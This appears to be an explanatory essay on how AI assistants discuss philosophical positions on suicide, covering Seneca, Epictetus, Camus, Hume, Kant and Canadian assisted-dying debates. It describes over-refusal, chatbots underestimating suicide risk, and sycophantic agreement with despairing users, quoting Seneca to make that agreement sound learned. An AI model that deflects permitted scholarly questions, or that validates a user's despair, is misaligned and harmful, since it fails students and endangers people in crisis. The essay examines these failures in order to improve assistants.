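# How AI Assistants Should Discuss Philosophical Positions on Suicide

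## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether a person may end their own life, and under what conditions. Plato condemned suicide but allowed exceptions. The Stoics, a school active in Greece and later in Rome, held that it can be justifiable when a person no longer has the means to live a flourishing life. Christian theologians prohibited it, and bioethicists today dispute whether a doctor may help a patient to die. People now also bring these arguments to AI assistants, general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each of these runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of human writing. People in distress use the same assistants, sometimes because nobody else is available. How an assistant should discuss philosophical positions on suicide therefore concerns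 both education and safety.

A reader in distress can call or text 988 in the United States, or find a helpline through Find A Helpline, the directory where the International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP) sends people who want help.

The World Health Organization (WHO) report *Suicide worldwide in 2021* estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide that year. Suicide was the third leading cause of death among people aged 15 to 29, an age when many first read Seneca or Camus in class. IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) notes that the total rose from 703,000 in 2019 while the age-adjusted rate fell from 9.0 to 8.9 per 100,000, which can happen when the population grows. WHO's *World Suicide Prevention Day 2026* (2026) puts the yearly total at more than 720,000.

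For each adult who died by suicide, more than 20 others may have attempted it, according to WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use*. Some people who attempt suicide talk to chatbots. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, cites data indicating that up to one in eight American adolescents use general-purpose or companion chatbots to fill a gap in mental health care.

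### One question from three people

Suppose three people ask an AI assistant why Seneca thought a wise person may end their own life. One is a student with an essay due. Another is a hospice ethicist preparing a talk on assisted dying, in which a clinician legally helps a patient die at the patient's request. The third said in their previous message that nothing matters any more.

The question about Seneca, a Roman Stoic of the first century, has a good scholarly answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suicide* explains that the Stoics thought human beings need certain "natural advantages", such as physical health, to be happy. They held that suicide may be justified for someone who lacks these, whatever that person's character, and that a wise person sees that leaving life neither raises nor lowers their virtue. Seneca went further, arguing that only living well has value, not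 living in itself, so a wise person "lives as long as he ought, not as long as he ...". A student needs roughly this answer, along with other philosophers' objections.

Seneca wrote about a wise person's judgment of their own life, and a hospice ethicist has to ask whether his argument carries over to a frightened patient whose judgment a clinician must assess. Vocabulary is also a problem, because an assistant that uses either "assisted suicide" or "assisted dying" without comment leans toward one side of the debate. On one common philosophical definition, a person's behavior is suicidal if they believe it will hasten their death and they intend to die by it. Many assisted deaths would meet that definition. Yet advocacy and professional organizations have largely succeeded in replacing "assisted suicide" with "assisted dying" in public debate, presumably, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy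 suggests, because the older term would lose them support.

Cicero, the Roman statesman who set out the Stoic case in his writings, described the decision as a weighing in which it is appropriate to stay alive when the things in accordance with nature predominate in one's life, and appropriate to depart when the contrary things do, or when one sees that they will. A student can examine an accurate summary of this view as a premise, but a person without hope, who has just written that nothing matters, may take it as an instruction to weigh their own life now, when they are least able to judge what lies ahead.

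So an assistant that always gives the scholarly summary serves the student well and the ethicist partly, but may endanger the third asker. Always giving only a hotline number is useless to the student and the ethicist. If the assistant adds a hotline number to every summary, the student can easily ignore it, but the third asker still receives a case for suicide and no acknowledgment of what they wrote.

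The same person may also fit more than one of these roles. The student may be the one in distress, and the ethicist may have a parent in the hospice. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that people can move toward crisis and back toward stability within a single conversation, so a correct guess about the asker at the start can be wrong twenty minutes later.

### Two errors

Treating a scholarly question as a crisis is the easier error to see. The student asks about a canonical text, and the assistant refuses and gives a hotline number. Researchers call this over-refusal, which means declining or deflecting a request that was safe to answer. The immediate harm is that the student doesn't learn an argument covered in any introduction to Stoic ethics.

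The same error can also hurt people in distress, which is more serious than inconveniencing students. Some people will presumably ask about Seneca first because a philosophical question may be easier to ask than a personal one. If the assistant shuts down the conversation because of the topic alone, they may well feel dismissed and say nothing further. Saltz and Leibowicz work from the assumption, which they don't present as a finding, that cutting off a user in crisis abandons them and may itself be harmful. Clinical practice also gives reasons to believe it. A safety plan, which a clinician and patient write together, lists warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact, and a hotline number is not a substitute for one. Some people avoid helplines because they fear involuntary hospitalization. Among adolescents with depression and anxiety, a "warm handoff", in which one provider connects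 the patient directly to the next, worked significantly better than an electronic referral. That result comes from human care and is only indirect evidence about chatbots, but it suggests that how a referral is made matters as well as whether it is made.

The opposite error is to treat a crisis as a scholarly question. The person who has just written that nothing matters receives several accurate paragraphs on natural advantages and the freedom of the wise. The reply ignores what they disclosed and gives them reasons for suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which chatbots underestimated suicide risk. They also note that families and survivors have alleged that chatbots contributed to deaths. Those are allegations, and suicide rarely has a single cause.

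Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, makes this error worse. It comes partly from training, because models that learn from people's ratings of answers come to favor agreeable ones. A skilled clinician acknowledges a despairing patient's pain and also gently questions the thinking that has grown up around it. An assistant that acknowledges the pain without questioning the thinking will agree with the user, and quoting Seneca can make that agreement sound learned.

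A developer has to weigh the error of treating a student as someone in crisis against the error of missing a crisis. Most people who ask about Seneca are probably studying him, so an assistant that reacts to the topic alone will often make the first error, which usually does little harm each time. The second error is rarer and can be irreversible. The possible loss of a life justifies a good deal of caution, but it does not show that refusing and giving a crisis response whenever there is doubt is the cautious option, because an abrupt crisis response may well harm people in crisis.

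Better prediction will not remove the difficulty either. Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center, estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years. Clinicians cannot say with any certainty which three or four, even with structured questionnaires and the patient in the room. An assistant usually knows less, because the strongest predictor is past behavior, particularly earlier attempts, and most AI systems have no access to that history. But an assistant can respond well without predicting who will die. It needs to notice signs of distress and respond to them, which would also help the other ninety-six or ninety-seven people.

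### Terms for people and for texts

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's own life, with or without a plan. Clinicians distinguish passive ideation, a wish to be dead without any intention to act, from active ideation, and also ask about planning, intent and preparation. The statement "Nothing matters any more" does not by itself establish any of these. It could express passive ideation, grief or frustration after a bad week, or it could be a quotation from the assigned reading. A friend would ask what the person meant, and whether an assistant should ask too is a large part of the problem.

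Contagion, also called the Werther effect after Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, is a rise in suicides after people are exposed to a suicide or to an account of one. The Papageno effect is a fall in suicidal ideation or suicides after people encounter accounts of someone who came through a crisis. It is named after a character in Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute* who despairs, listens to others, and lives. Both effects concern stories about people and are not directly about arguments, but an essay by Seneca combines argument with admiring stories about people.

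Safe messaging guidelines are published advice on how to speak or write about suicide in public without raising risk. They tell writers, for instance, to leave out methods, avoid presenting a death as heroic or as the result of one cause, and say where to find help. They are usually meant for journalists and others who address the public. A philosophy seminar has a different purpose, since its members must be able to state the case for a view they may reject, and some of the texts they read praise particular deaths. An assistant falls between these settings because it speaks to one person at a time, as a tutor does, while its developer's choices, like an editor's, reach millions of people.

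### How developers build and guard an assistant

Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in a text by adjusting its internal numbers over an enormous quantity of writing. They then train it on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which people or other models score its answers and the training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. When they release the model in a product, they add further safeguards, including standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, rules about permitted use, and classifiers, which are models used here to sort messages or conversations by signs of risk.

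Either error can arise at more than one of these points. Training can leave a model too quick to refuse, and a classifier can interrupt a model that was answering well. Saltz and Leibowicz compared public documents in February 2026 and found that the companies had also made different choices. Anthropic listed a suicide and self-harm classifier that triggers a crisis banner. Google described redirecting Gemini users to crisis results, without continuing the conversation, when a prompt had a high probability of concerning suicide or self-harm. OpenAI emphasized "empathic validation" while directing the user to professional care. If a system misreads the student's question about Seneca and Stoicism, a banner can still appear above a full answer, whereas a redirect replaces the answer.

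The question does not contain the word "suicide". This is faithful to the source, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, citing John Cooper, that neither ancient Greek nor Latin had a single word that matches the modern term. A filter that searches for the word would let all three askers through, but would stop a student who had pasted in the title of an encyclopedia entry. A more capable classifier would recognize the topic, but if it reads one message at a time, it must still treat the three alike because they all typed the same ten words. The information that distinguishes them is elsewhere in the conversation, or in something they have not yet written.

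## What Stoic and existentialist texts say about suicide

Seneca's view that a wise person may end their own life rests on a theory of value that the first Stoics developed in Athens almost three centuries before he was born. Their books survive only as fragments, but the ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius gives a usable summary of the theory in *Vitae philosophorum* (translated 1925). Seneca's famous lines on suicide are conclusions from premises that a reader can dispute, but they sound like advice when quoted without the theory.

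### The Stoic argument

The argument starts from the premise that only virtue is good. The Stoics reasoned that whatever is good must benefit the person who has it, just as whatever is hot must warm. They counted prudence, justice and courage as good, but not health or wealth, which a person can use badly. They held that someone who has the virtues has everything happiness requires.

The Stoics called life and health "indifferent" because they neither make a person happy nor prevent happiness. They still thought people had reason to care about life and health, unlike whether the number of hairs on a person's head is odd or even, which is indifferent in the usual English sense. Life and health help a person to live naturally, so the Stoics called them "preferred" and put death and disease among the things to reject. A Stoic would therefore go on living unless there was a particular reason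 not to.

The Stoics call an act appropriate (*kathēkon*) if it has a reasonable defence. Taking care of one's health is appropriate unconditionally, while sacrificing one's property is appropriate only in some circumstances. Since the Stoics hold that death is not an evil, they cannot call leaving life wrong merely because it ends in death. To conclude that leaving life is sometimes appropriate, they must also say which circumstances would provide a reasonable defence.

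Diogenes Laertius reports the Stoic view that the wise person will leave life "for reasonable cause", which may be the good of their country or friends, or intolerable pain, mutilation or incurable disease. *The Stoics' Five Reasons for Suicide*, a fragment attributed to Chrysippus but possibly by a later Stoic, compares life to a banquet that can break up for five reasons: an urgent call from elsewhere, such as the need to save one's city; a tyrant who forces people into shameful acts; long illness; poverty; and the loss of one's mind. The last reason is awkward because a person who is losing their mind is also losing the judgment on which the rest of the argument relies, and the author does not explain who then decides.

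The weighing test comes from Cicero's *De Finibus* (*On Ends*). Cicero has a character, Cato, present the Stoic case, and argues against much of Stoic ethics in the next book, so the passage does not state his own view. Cato weighs only natural things such as health, whether a person has them now or can expect them, and leaves out happiness and virtue. He therefore concludes that a wise person, who is happy by definition, may have reason to leave life, while it is "sometimes the duty of a fool to remain in life though he is miserable". "Fool" here means anyone who is not perfectly wise. Cato adds that a longer spell of misery gives no further reason to leave life.

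The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's explanation, that people need natural advantages to be happy, fits the later Stoics Panaetius and Posidonius better than it fits the position Cicero reports. Panaetius and Posidonius held that virtue is not enough for happiness without health and some means of living. On the stricter view that Cicero reports, unhappiness is not a reason to leave life.

Plutarch, a Greek critic of the Stoics who wrote around 100 CE, thought it absurd that health and disease could decide whether a happy person should go on living if health is not a good and disease is not an evil. The Stoics reply that virtue consists in choosing well among natural things such as health, so a wise person can have good reason to choose one over another even though none of them affects their happiness. This reply is coherent, but choosing this way is hard.

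In Letter 70 of *Moral Letters to Lucilius*, Seneca writes that the wise person may begin to consider suicide as soon as repeated troubles disturb their peace of mind, and he rejects the view that everyone must wait for a natural death. He does not reserve the choice for great men, and he praises gladiators and captives, people at the bottom of Roman society, for the same resolve that others admired in statesmen. He is less certain about cases where an outside power is about to put a person to death. There he finds "many arguments to pull us in either direction" and no general rule about whether to wait, though he approves of Socrates' decision to wait thirty days in prison.

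Letter 77 is harder to defend. Marcellinus, a friend with a long and troublesome illness that was "by no means hopeless", asked his friends for advice about dying. A timid friend urged him to do what he had already decided, and a flatterer said what he thought would please him. A Stoic, whom Seneca praises above the others, told him that living is no great matter, since slaves and animals do it too. Nobody in the account asks whether Marcellinus could learn to bear the illness. Seneca adds that the reasons for leaving life need not be momentous, and he presents the death that followed as easy and instructive. Safe messaging guidelines warn against describing suicide this way.

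Epictetus, a former slave who taught a generation or two after Seneca, returned often to the image of an open door. In one passage he points to children who stop playing a game when it is no longer fun. In another he compares troubles to smoke in a house, where he stays if the smoke is moderate and leaves if there is too much. He is answering pupils who complain that their lives are unbearable, and he tells them that if they stay, they should stop complaining. Stephens (2014), in *Epictetus on Fearing Death*, reads the image mainly as a remedy for fear, because someone who knows they are not trapped has less reason to dread a tyrant or an illness. On this reading, leaving is reasonable only when a person is permanently losing the ability to fill their roles in life and has no reason to expect improvement.

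### Restraints in the same authors

Letter 78, which directly follows Marcellinus's story, gives nearly the opposite advice. Lucilius has a lingering illness, and Seneca writes that he himself had a much worse case of it as a young man and often felt an impulse to end his life. He held back because his kind old father could not have borne the loss, and he concluded that "sometimes it is an act of bravery even to live". He credits his recovery to his studies and to the friends who sat at his bedside. He then suggests things Lucilius can do, from following the doctor's orders to recalling things he has admired. The letter is a first-person account of coming through a crisis, much like the stories behind the Papageno effect.

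In Letter 104, *On Care of Health and Peace of Mind*, Seneca, now an old man, treats staying alive for someone else as an obligation. His wife Paulina worries about his health, so he looks after himself for her sake. He writes that a good person should sometimes hold on to life, even in great suffering, for the people they love. He calls anyone who will not do so *delicatus*, which Richard Gummere's translation renders as "voluptuary" and Sententiae Antiquae's *After 100 Letters, Seneca Mentions His Wife* (2023) as "truly selfish". Repeating this harsh judgment to someone in despair, who may already feel like a burden, would be cruel. Philosophically, though, it corrects Seneca's claim in Letter 70 that a person's death need be acceptable "to himself alone".

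Seneca also worried about the attraction of death. In *On Despising Death* (Letter 24), he mostly argues Lucilius out of fear, then turns to the opposite danger. He says too many people have given in to "the lust for death", an unreflecting tendency that affects noble and cowardly people alike. Even when reason favors leaving life, he says, nobody should act on the impulse hastily. He describes people who are tired of waking and sleeping and who find life superfluous rather than painful, and he admits that "philosophy itself pushes us on" toward this state. In Letter 77, Seneca commends the Stoic adviser, who mentions the same daily routine as something that can make a person want to die. The letters give advice for different occasions, and Seneca never reconciles them.

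In *Discourses* 1.9, Epictetus imagines his pupils asking permission to throw off the body and return to God. He tells them to wait until God gives the signal: "Wait, do not foolishly depart." Elsewhere he tells of a friend who had resolved to die "for no reason at all". Epictetus argued with him and, with difficulty, changed his mind. He says there that such a death takes away a friend, a companion and a fellow citizen.

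Scholars disagree about what God's signal is. John Rist and Arthur Droge take Epictetus to mean that permission must come from God and not from the person, so a reader who feels ready to die still lacks it. Stephens replies that people can recognize such a signal only through their own sober judgment of their circumstances. On this reading, the decision remains theirs, and whether it is right depends on how good their judgment is. Epictetus evidently did not think that respecting a friend's judgment required him to keep quiet.

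### An ordinary reader in despair

In these texts, the argument covers ordinary people as well as the Stoic sage, a perfectly wise person so rare that the Stoics themselves struggled to name one. Cicero applies the weighing test to wise and unwise people alike, and Seneca's gladiators were not sages. An assistant would be wrong about the texts if it told a student that the argument applies only to sages.

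By Stoic standards, a decision to die made in despair lacks the reasonable defence that would make it appropriate. The Stoics required a person considering suicide to weigh their whole situation, including what is likely to come, and despair prevents this. They defined grief as an irrational contraction of the mind, and Diogenes Laertius records that one form of it hinders people from "viewing the situation as a whole". Chrysippus even thought that melancholy could make a person lose their virtue. Cicero's Cato also rules out misery itself as a justification, and the Stoics expected the person to take others into account.

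Someone with an incurable disease and intolerable pain, who reasons calmly and has thought about their family, could still meet the Stoic conditions without being a sage, and modern arguments about assisted dying start with such cases. Some critics doubt that even a sage could decide well. Martha Nussbaum, whom Stephens quotes, objects that a Stoic who decides on suicide has become as entangled in the world's evils as an angry person.

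The practical weakness of the argument is that the person doing the weighing must also judge whether they are fit to do it, and despair can feel like clear thinking. The Stoics don't permit suicide for the person who wrote that nothing matters and then asked about Seneca, but that person could easily believe they do.

### Camus on the absurd

Seneca describes people sick of waking and sleeping and waking again, and Albert Camus describes a similar weariness in his essay *The Myth of Sisyphus* (1942). Camus, a French writer born in Algeria, is usually called an existentialist, though he rejected the label. His example is a man whose week passes between streetcar, office and bed until one day he asks why. Camus asks whether finding no answer would give the man a reason to die. He does not claim that this reasoning explains why people die by suicide. Near the beginning of the essay, he writes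 that suicide rarely results from reflection and that what sets off a crisis is almost always impossible to verify.

Camus uses "the absurd" to mean the relation between people's wish for the world to make sense and the world's lack of meaning. Neither is absurd alone, so the absurd exists only as long as someone wants meaning that the world lacks.

Camus then argues that people wrongly infer "life is not worth living" from "life has no meaning". A friendship, for instance, can be worth having without serving any purpose in the universe. He also argues that suicide fails as an answer to the absurd because it removes the person who was asking. He makes a similar charge against religious thinkers such as Søren Kierkegaard, who recognized the absurd and then leapt into faith. Camus calls that leap "philosophical suicide" because it gives up the demand for clarity to escape the world's silence.

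The remaining option is to live with both, and Camus draws three consequences from this, which are revolt, freedom and passion. Revolt means continuing to face the absurd without resigning oneself to it or hoping that it will go away. Camus therefore considers suicide the opposite of revolt, because it is acceptance taken to its limit. Freedom is release from the belief that one's life must serve a purpose fixed in advance, which lets a person attend to what is in front of them. Passion is the wish for as much conscious experience as possible. Here Camus directly disagrees with Seneca, whose wise person cares about the quality of life and not its quantity. Camus wants the most living rather than the best, and holds that nothing can make forty lucid years equal to sixty. The essay ends with Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to push a rock uphill forever, walking back down to start again, and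 Camus says we must imagine him happy.

If suicide ends the absurd, it is not obvious why that should count against suicide, unless one shares Camus's assumption that facing the truth has value. In *The Rebel* (1951), he tried to answer this by arguing that anyone who keeps confronting the absurd has already accepted life as a good, but this will not persuade a person who wants to stop. Thomas Nagel, in *The Absurd* (1971), found Camus's defiance romantic and slightly self-pitying. Nagel argued that if nothing matters, then that does not matter either, and a person can live with irony instead of heroism or despair.

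Camus answers someone who has concluded that life lacks meaning, and he has much less to offer a reader whose distress comes from pain, grief or depression.

### Schopenhauer and Améry

Despite his pessimism, the nineteenth-century German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer rejects suicide in *The World as Will and Representation* (1818) on metaphysical grounds. He held that a blind striving, which he called the will, underlies everything, and that each person is a temporary appearance of it. In his view, people suffer because they will, and they find release only when willing subsides, as he thought it did in saints and ascetics, who turn away from life's pleasures. He argued that someone who dies by suicide turns away from life's sorrows instead, still wanting life and objecting only to its conditions, so the act affirms the will. The death ends one appearance but leaves the will unchanged,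 much as a rainbow stays in place while the drops of water change.

Few philosophers now accept the metaphysics, but part of the observation holds without it. Wanting a particular suffering to stop is different from wanting not to live, and a person may mistake one for the other.

In a later essay, *On Suicide* (1851), Schopenhauer attacked the clergy and the laws that treated suicide as a crime. He also called suicide a clumsy experiment, a phrase that *On rational suicide*, a study of the Stoic open-door argument, cites at its start. He meant that the act puts a question to nature but destroys the consciousness that would have received the answer. His contempt was for those who condemned people who die by suicide, though the phrase alone sounds like contempt for the people themselves.

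Jean Améry, an Austrian-born essayist who survived Auschwitz, objected to judging suicide from the outside. In *On Suicide* (1976) he used the term "voluntary death" because the usual German word means self-murder. He argued that philosophers and psychologists reason by a logic of life in which survival is always the aim, so their arguments don't address a person who no longer shares that aim. He tried to describe that person's situation from within, including humiliation and a sense of failure, and he insisted that people belong to themselves before they belong to society or its doctors. He denied that the book was an apology for suicide, although it plainly defends a right to choose it. He also conceded that death may free a person from something but does not leave them free to do anything. Améry died by suicide in 1978. His death is not evidence for or against his argument, and the book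 should not be read as an explanation of his death.

Schopenhauer would probably have said that the suicidal person Améry describes still wants life, but on better terms. Améry could have replied that Schopenhauer was another outsider explaining what someone else really wants. Améry is persuasive that outsiders often fail to grasp what such suffering is like. But the sufferer doesn't necessarily know best what will come after it, because people can describe their pain exactly and still be wrong about their future.

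### Famous lines without their arguments

A short answer has room for only a line or two from each author, and the best-known lines are often the ones that most need context. For example, Seneca writes in Letter 70 that the wise person lives "as long as he ought, not as long as he can", meaning that a person may stop living before they have to. Quoted alone, this line gives only half of his view, because in Letter 104 he writes that a good person should live not as long as it pleases him "but as long as he ought", meaning that a person should carry on after they would like to stop.

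Epictetus's line "The door is open" sounds like an invitation to suicide when quoted alone. He wanted his pupils to lose their fear, but he also told them to wait, and he worked hard to keep a friend alive.

Translation can do similar damage. In one English version of Cicero, a person whose circumstances are mostly contrary to nature has a "duty" to depart from life, and someone in despair could read that as an order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a translation with "appropriate" instead. R. D. Hicks chose "duty" for the same Greek concept in his translation of Diogenes Laertius, but added a note calling it a very inadequate rendering because the Stoics also applied the Greek term to the behavior of plants and animals.

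In a 1955 preface to *The Myth of Sisyphus*, Camus wrote that "even if one does not believe in God, suicide is not legitimate." People who know only the essay's opening sentence, "There is but one truly serious philosophical problem, and that is suicide," may suppose that he recommended suicide, or at least left the matter open.

Reassuring quotations can also mislead. Seneca did not oppose suicide, but a student would think he did if an assistant, trying to be careful, quoted only his line about the bravery of living. A little later in the same letter, he advises Lucilius to "despise death".

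## What moral philosophy and bioethics say about suicide

The Stoics asked whether a person had good enough reasons to end their life. Christian theologians held that the decision was not the person's to make, and much of the modern philosophy of suicide began as an argument against that view.

### Aquinas, Hume and Kant

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes three arguments by the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas that suicide is always wrong. He held that it goes against the natural self-love that leads people to preserve themselves, injures the community the person belongs to, and usurps God's right to decide when his gift of life ends.

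The appeal to nature is weak. John Donne, the English poet and priest, pointed out around 1607 that if a natural law of self-preservation ruled out suicide, it would also rule out every other act of self-denial, yet the Church honored martyrs. The appeal to God has force for someone who already believes that God retains authority over life, but comparing life to a gift doesn't support it much, because a gift normally belongs to whoever receives it. The argument about the community needs no theology, which is why secular writers still use it. It shows that a suicide can wrong other people, but not that every suicide does, or that this wrong always outweighs the person's suffering.

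The Scottish philosopher David Hume answered all three in "Of Suicide", published after his death in 1776. If the divine order means the causal laws of nature, he argued, then people interfere with it whenever they treat a disease or divert a river, and nobody calls that impious. If it means rules that reason discovers and that lead to happiness, a suicide that spares someone a life of misery may comply with them. If it means whatever God allows to happen, suicide is part of that order too.

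Hume's comparison with diverting rivers refutes the claim that shortening life is wrong simply because it interferes with nature. A believer can accept the comparison and still hold that God has forbidden suicide. Hume's argument that nothing happens without God's consent would also justify murder, since God would have consented to it in the same sense.

Hume thought that our duties to others don't require us to endure great suffering for the sake of a "frivolous advantage" to society. He added that when a person's life burdens others, their death may deserve praise. That passage is dangerous to give someone in distress, and its reasoning is poor. Suicidal people often believe they are a burden when those around them would strongly disagree, and Hume offers no way to tell whether the belief is true. He also trusted the natural fear of death to stop anyone from acting rashly, but fear is a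 weak safeguard because suicidal crises can be short and many people in them are ambivalent.

Immanuel Kant opposed suicide on grounds that do not require belief in God. He held that duties exist only because people have rational wills and can bind themselves to moral principles. He therefore argued that someone who commits suicide to escape trouble destroys their rational will, the source of morality in them, for the sake of something less valuable. Kant called this "disposing of oneself as a mere means to some discretionary end".

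Kant's argument is strongest where Hume's is weakest, on the worth of people who are miserable, ill or dependent on others. If people have worth because they are persons, they keep all of it in those conditions. The argument is weaker for a person whose illness will soon destroy their ability to reason. Someone with early dementia could say that they respect their rational will by not outliving it, and Kant's premises don't clearly rule that out. The worth of rational beings also doesn't imply that each of them must live as long as possible.

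### Can suicide be rational?

Whether suicide can be rational is a separate question from whether it is permissible, since people may have a right to make foolish choices, and a rational choice can still wrong someone else. Philosophers who think suicide can be rational usually require that the person be competent, have accurate information about their condition and prospects, and act on values they have held for some time. In 1975, the American moral philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that the person compare their possible futures as they would if they had full information and considered all their desires, including those they don't feel at the moment.

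Brandt himself recognized the main difficulty, which is that depression changes how people estimate the future. Good outcomes seem less likely than they are, and past pleasures become hard to recall. Psychiatrists often assess competence by asking whether a patient can understand the relevant facts, appreciate that the facts apply to them, reason about the options and express a choice. A depressed person may meet most of these criteria and still fail to appreciate that their own condition could improve. Their reasoning can then be flawless even though it starts from the belief that nothing will ever get better, which may be a symptom of the depression.

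*Medical Assistance in Dying and Mental Disorder* (2026), a report to Canada's Parliament by the Special Joint Committee on Medical Assistance in Dying, includes testimony that provides some evidence for this objection. Brian Mishara, a professor, cited research that over 90% of Canadians who die by suicide had a diagnosed or diagnosable mental illness. That figure may be too high, because researchers often make such diagnoses after the death by interviewing relatives who know the person died by suicide. A diagnosis also doesn't show that the illness caused the decision. Karin Neufeld, a psychiatrist, described a man who in her view would have met the criteria for an assisted death, and who later improved and wanted to live. One case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a careful assessor can find that someone who will recover qualifies.

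Defenders of rational suicide reply that not every wish to die comes from illness. A person with weeks to live may want to die sooner without being depressed or mistaken about anything. Mental illness also does not always remove competence. Pierre Gagnon, a psychiatrist who opposes assisted dying for mental illness alone, told the committee that he had found some patients with mental disorders capable of refusing life-saving treatment.

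This reply succeeds against the claim that suicide is never rational, but in practice, like the Stoic test, it has the weakness of relying on the judgment of the person in despair. Other people can check a prognosis of terminal cancer more easily than the belief that one will never be happy again.

### Velleman, Battin and Hecht

The philosopher J. David Velleman revived Kant's argument against suicide in "A Right of Self-Termination?" (1999). He argues that a person's good matters only because the person matters, so it makes no sense to destroy the person for the sake of that good. He therefore rejects the common assumption that people may choose death if it would benefit them. He allows an exception when unbearable suffering is already breaking down someone's capacity to live as a rational being. Critics reply that people can value themselves highly and still decide that their lives have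 gone on long enough.

Velleman's earlier paper, "Against the Right to Die" (1992), makes a more practical argument. Someone invited to dinner can accept or decline, but can no longer be absent without having chosen to be. Similarly, a patient with an official right to die can no longer stay alive by default. Relatives may wonder why the patient has not used the right, and the patient may feel obliged to justify going on living. The option can therefore harm even a patient who would choose wisely. Velleman accepts that death is sometimes best for a patient, but he would rather leave doctors some unwritten discretion than give patients a formal right. But withholding the option also harms people who want it, and we cannot tell from his argument which harm is greater.

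Margaret Pabst Battin, an American philosopher and bioethicist, argues that suicide can protect human dignity in some circumstances, and that people then have a fundamental right to it. Kant, by contrast, thought that suicide violates human dignity. In *Ethical Issues in Suicide* (1982), Battin asks whether the person can reason, sees the world realistically and has adequate information, and whether death would spare them harm and fit their most basic interests. A suicide in acute despair would usually fail several of these tests.

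Jennifer Michael Hecht, a historian and poet, wrote *Stay* (2013) after two friends died by suicide. She wanted reasons to live that do not depend on God. She argues that people owe it to their communities to stay, partly because one suicide can lead to others. They also owe it to their future selves, who may be grateful and who have no say in the decision. The appeal to the community is Aquinas's argument with an empirical premise instead of a metaphysical one. It could backfire with a person who already feels guilty, who may hear only that they are failing other people again. Hecht tries to avoid this by telling readers that others need them and by thanking them for staying. The appeal to the future self addresses the distortion that worried Brandt, because a person can doubt their forecast without having to feel hopeful. It is weakest for someone whose future is short and predictable.

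### Suicide and assisted dying

A right to die could mean a right to be free from interference or a right to other people's help. An argument that people own their bodies supports at most a right to be free from interference, so a defense of assisted dying needs further premises about what doctors are permitted or obligated to do.

Helping someone die by suicide remains a crime in Canada, but since 2016 the law has exempted doctors and nurse practitioners who provide medical assistance in dying (MAID) if certain conditions are met. The patient must be a capable adult who makes a voluntary request and has a serious and incurable illness, disease or disability. They must also be in an advanced state of irreversible decline, with suffering they find intolerable and that nobody can relieve in a way they accept. Two independent practitioners must agree, and the patient can withdraw at any time.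 Oregon's assisted-dying law explicitly states that a death under its terms does not count as suicide.

Clinicians distinguish suicidality from a reasoned request for assisted death by looking at the person's state of mind. In guidance issued in March 2026, the Canadian Psychiatric Association tells assessors to determine whether a request comes from acute distress, from suicidal ideation as a symptom, or from a reasoned wish to die because of a medical condition. They may not assess anyone in an acute suicidal crisis.

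Many people dispute the distinction between assisted death and suicide, partly because many assisted deaths fit the common philosophical definition of suicide. The American Association of Suicidology argued in 2017 that the two differ but retired the statement in 2023. In 2025, IASP took a position against both euthanasia and assisted suicide. K. Sonu Gaind, a Toronto psychiatrist, told the parliamentary committee that the suffering behind many requests from people who are not dying involves the same factors that raise suicide risk, so nobody can separate the two. Mona Gupta, a psychiatrist in Montreal, answered that clinicians already evaluate suicide risk in patients with physical illnesses. She asked why a history of suicidality should exclude people with only a mental disorder but not people who also have a physical one.

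About 7% of contacts to Canada's suicide crisis helpline, almost 70,000 calls and texts, mention medical assistance in dying (MAID). Of those, 74% reported thoughts of suicide in the previous two days, compared with 48% of other contacts. So thoughts of MAID and suicide overlap among people who contact a suicide helpline, though the figures don't describe patients who formally request MAID from a clinician. The distinction between MAID and suicide looks sound for a person dying of cancer who has asked steadily for months, but it is much weaker for a person who is not dying and whose suffering might respond to treatment, money or company.

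### The disability-rights objection

In 2021 Canada opened medical assistance in dying to people whose natural death is not reasonably foreseeable, under rules known as Track 2. Krista Carr of Inclusion Canada, a disability organization, objects that everyone eligible under Track 2 is disabled and not dying. A disabled person who says they want to die may be assessed for an assisted death, when anyone else would receive suicide prevention. This difference implies that disabled lives are less worth saving. The United Nations committee on disability rights has recommended that Canada repeal Track 2.

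Disability advocates also doubt that these choices are free. Neil Belanger of Indigenous Disability Canada told the parliamentary committee that a request is not voluntary if a lack of support prompts it. The psychiatric guidance excludes people whose suffering has mainly social causes, but Professor Catherine Frazee testified that assessors already fail to separate social causes from medical ones in people with stable disabilities.

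Supporters of Track 2 reply that a competent disabled adult is as entitled as anyone to decide what suffering to bear, and that refusing everyone to protect some is paternalistic. Disabled people have made this argument themselves. Two Quebecers with serious disabilities, Jean Truchon and Nicole Gladu, brought the case that led to Track 2.

The two sides interpret the same statistics differently. Jocelyn Downie, a law professor who supports access, said that well over 90% of disabled people who receive MAID have disability supports, and that deprivation does not drive requests. But she was describing all MAID deaths since 2016, and most of those people were already dying. Track 2 accounted for only 732 people in 2024, or 4.4% of MAID deaths, so the overall figures could easily hide a pattern among them. Women made up 57% of Track 2 deaths that year. Critics see this as a sign of vulnerability,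 while Daphne Gilbert, another law professor, notes that women are more likely to have chronic conditions and less likely to die from them. The figures are consistent with both explanations.

The autonomy reply is a good answer to the demand that disabled people never have this choice, but it does not address the complaint that a government may offer someone an assisted death sooner than adequate housing or home care. A person could consistently support Track 2 and think that complaint entirely justified.

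### Assisted dying for mental illness in Canada

Canadian law excludes people whose only medical condition is a mental illness from medical assistance in dying. Parliament passed the exclusion in 2021 with an expiry date, which it has since postponed twice, most recently to 17 March 2027. In June 2026, after hearing 44 witnesses, the Special Joint Committee on Medical Assistance in Dying recommended keeping the exclusion indefinitely.

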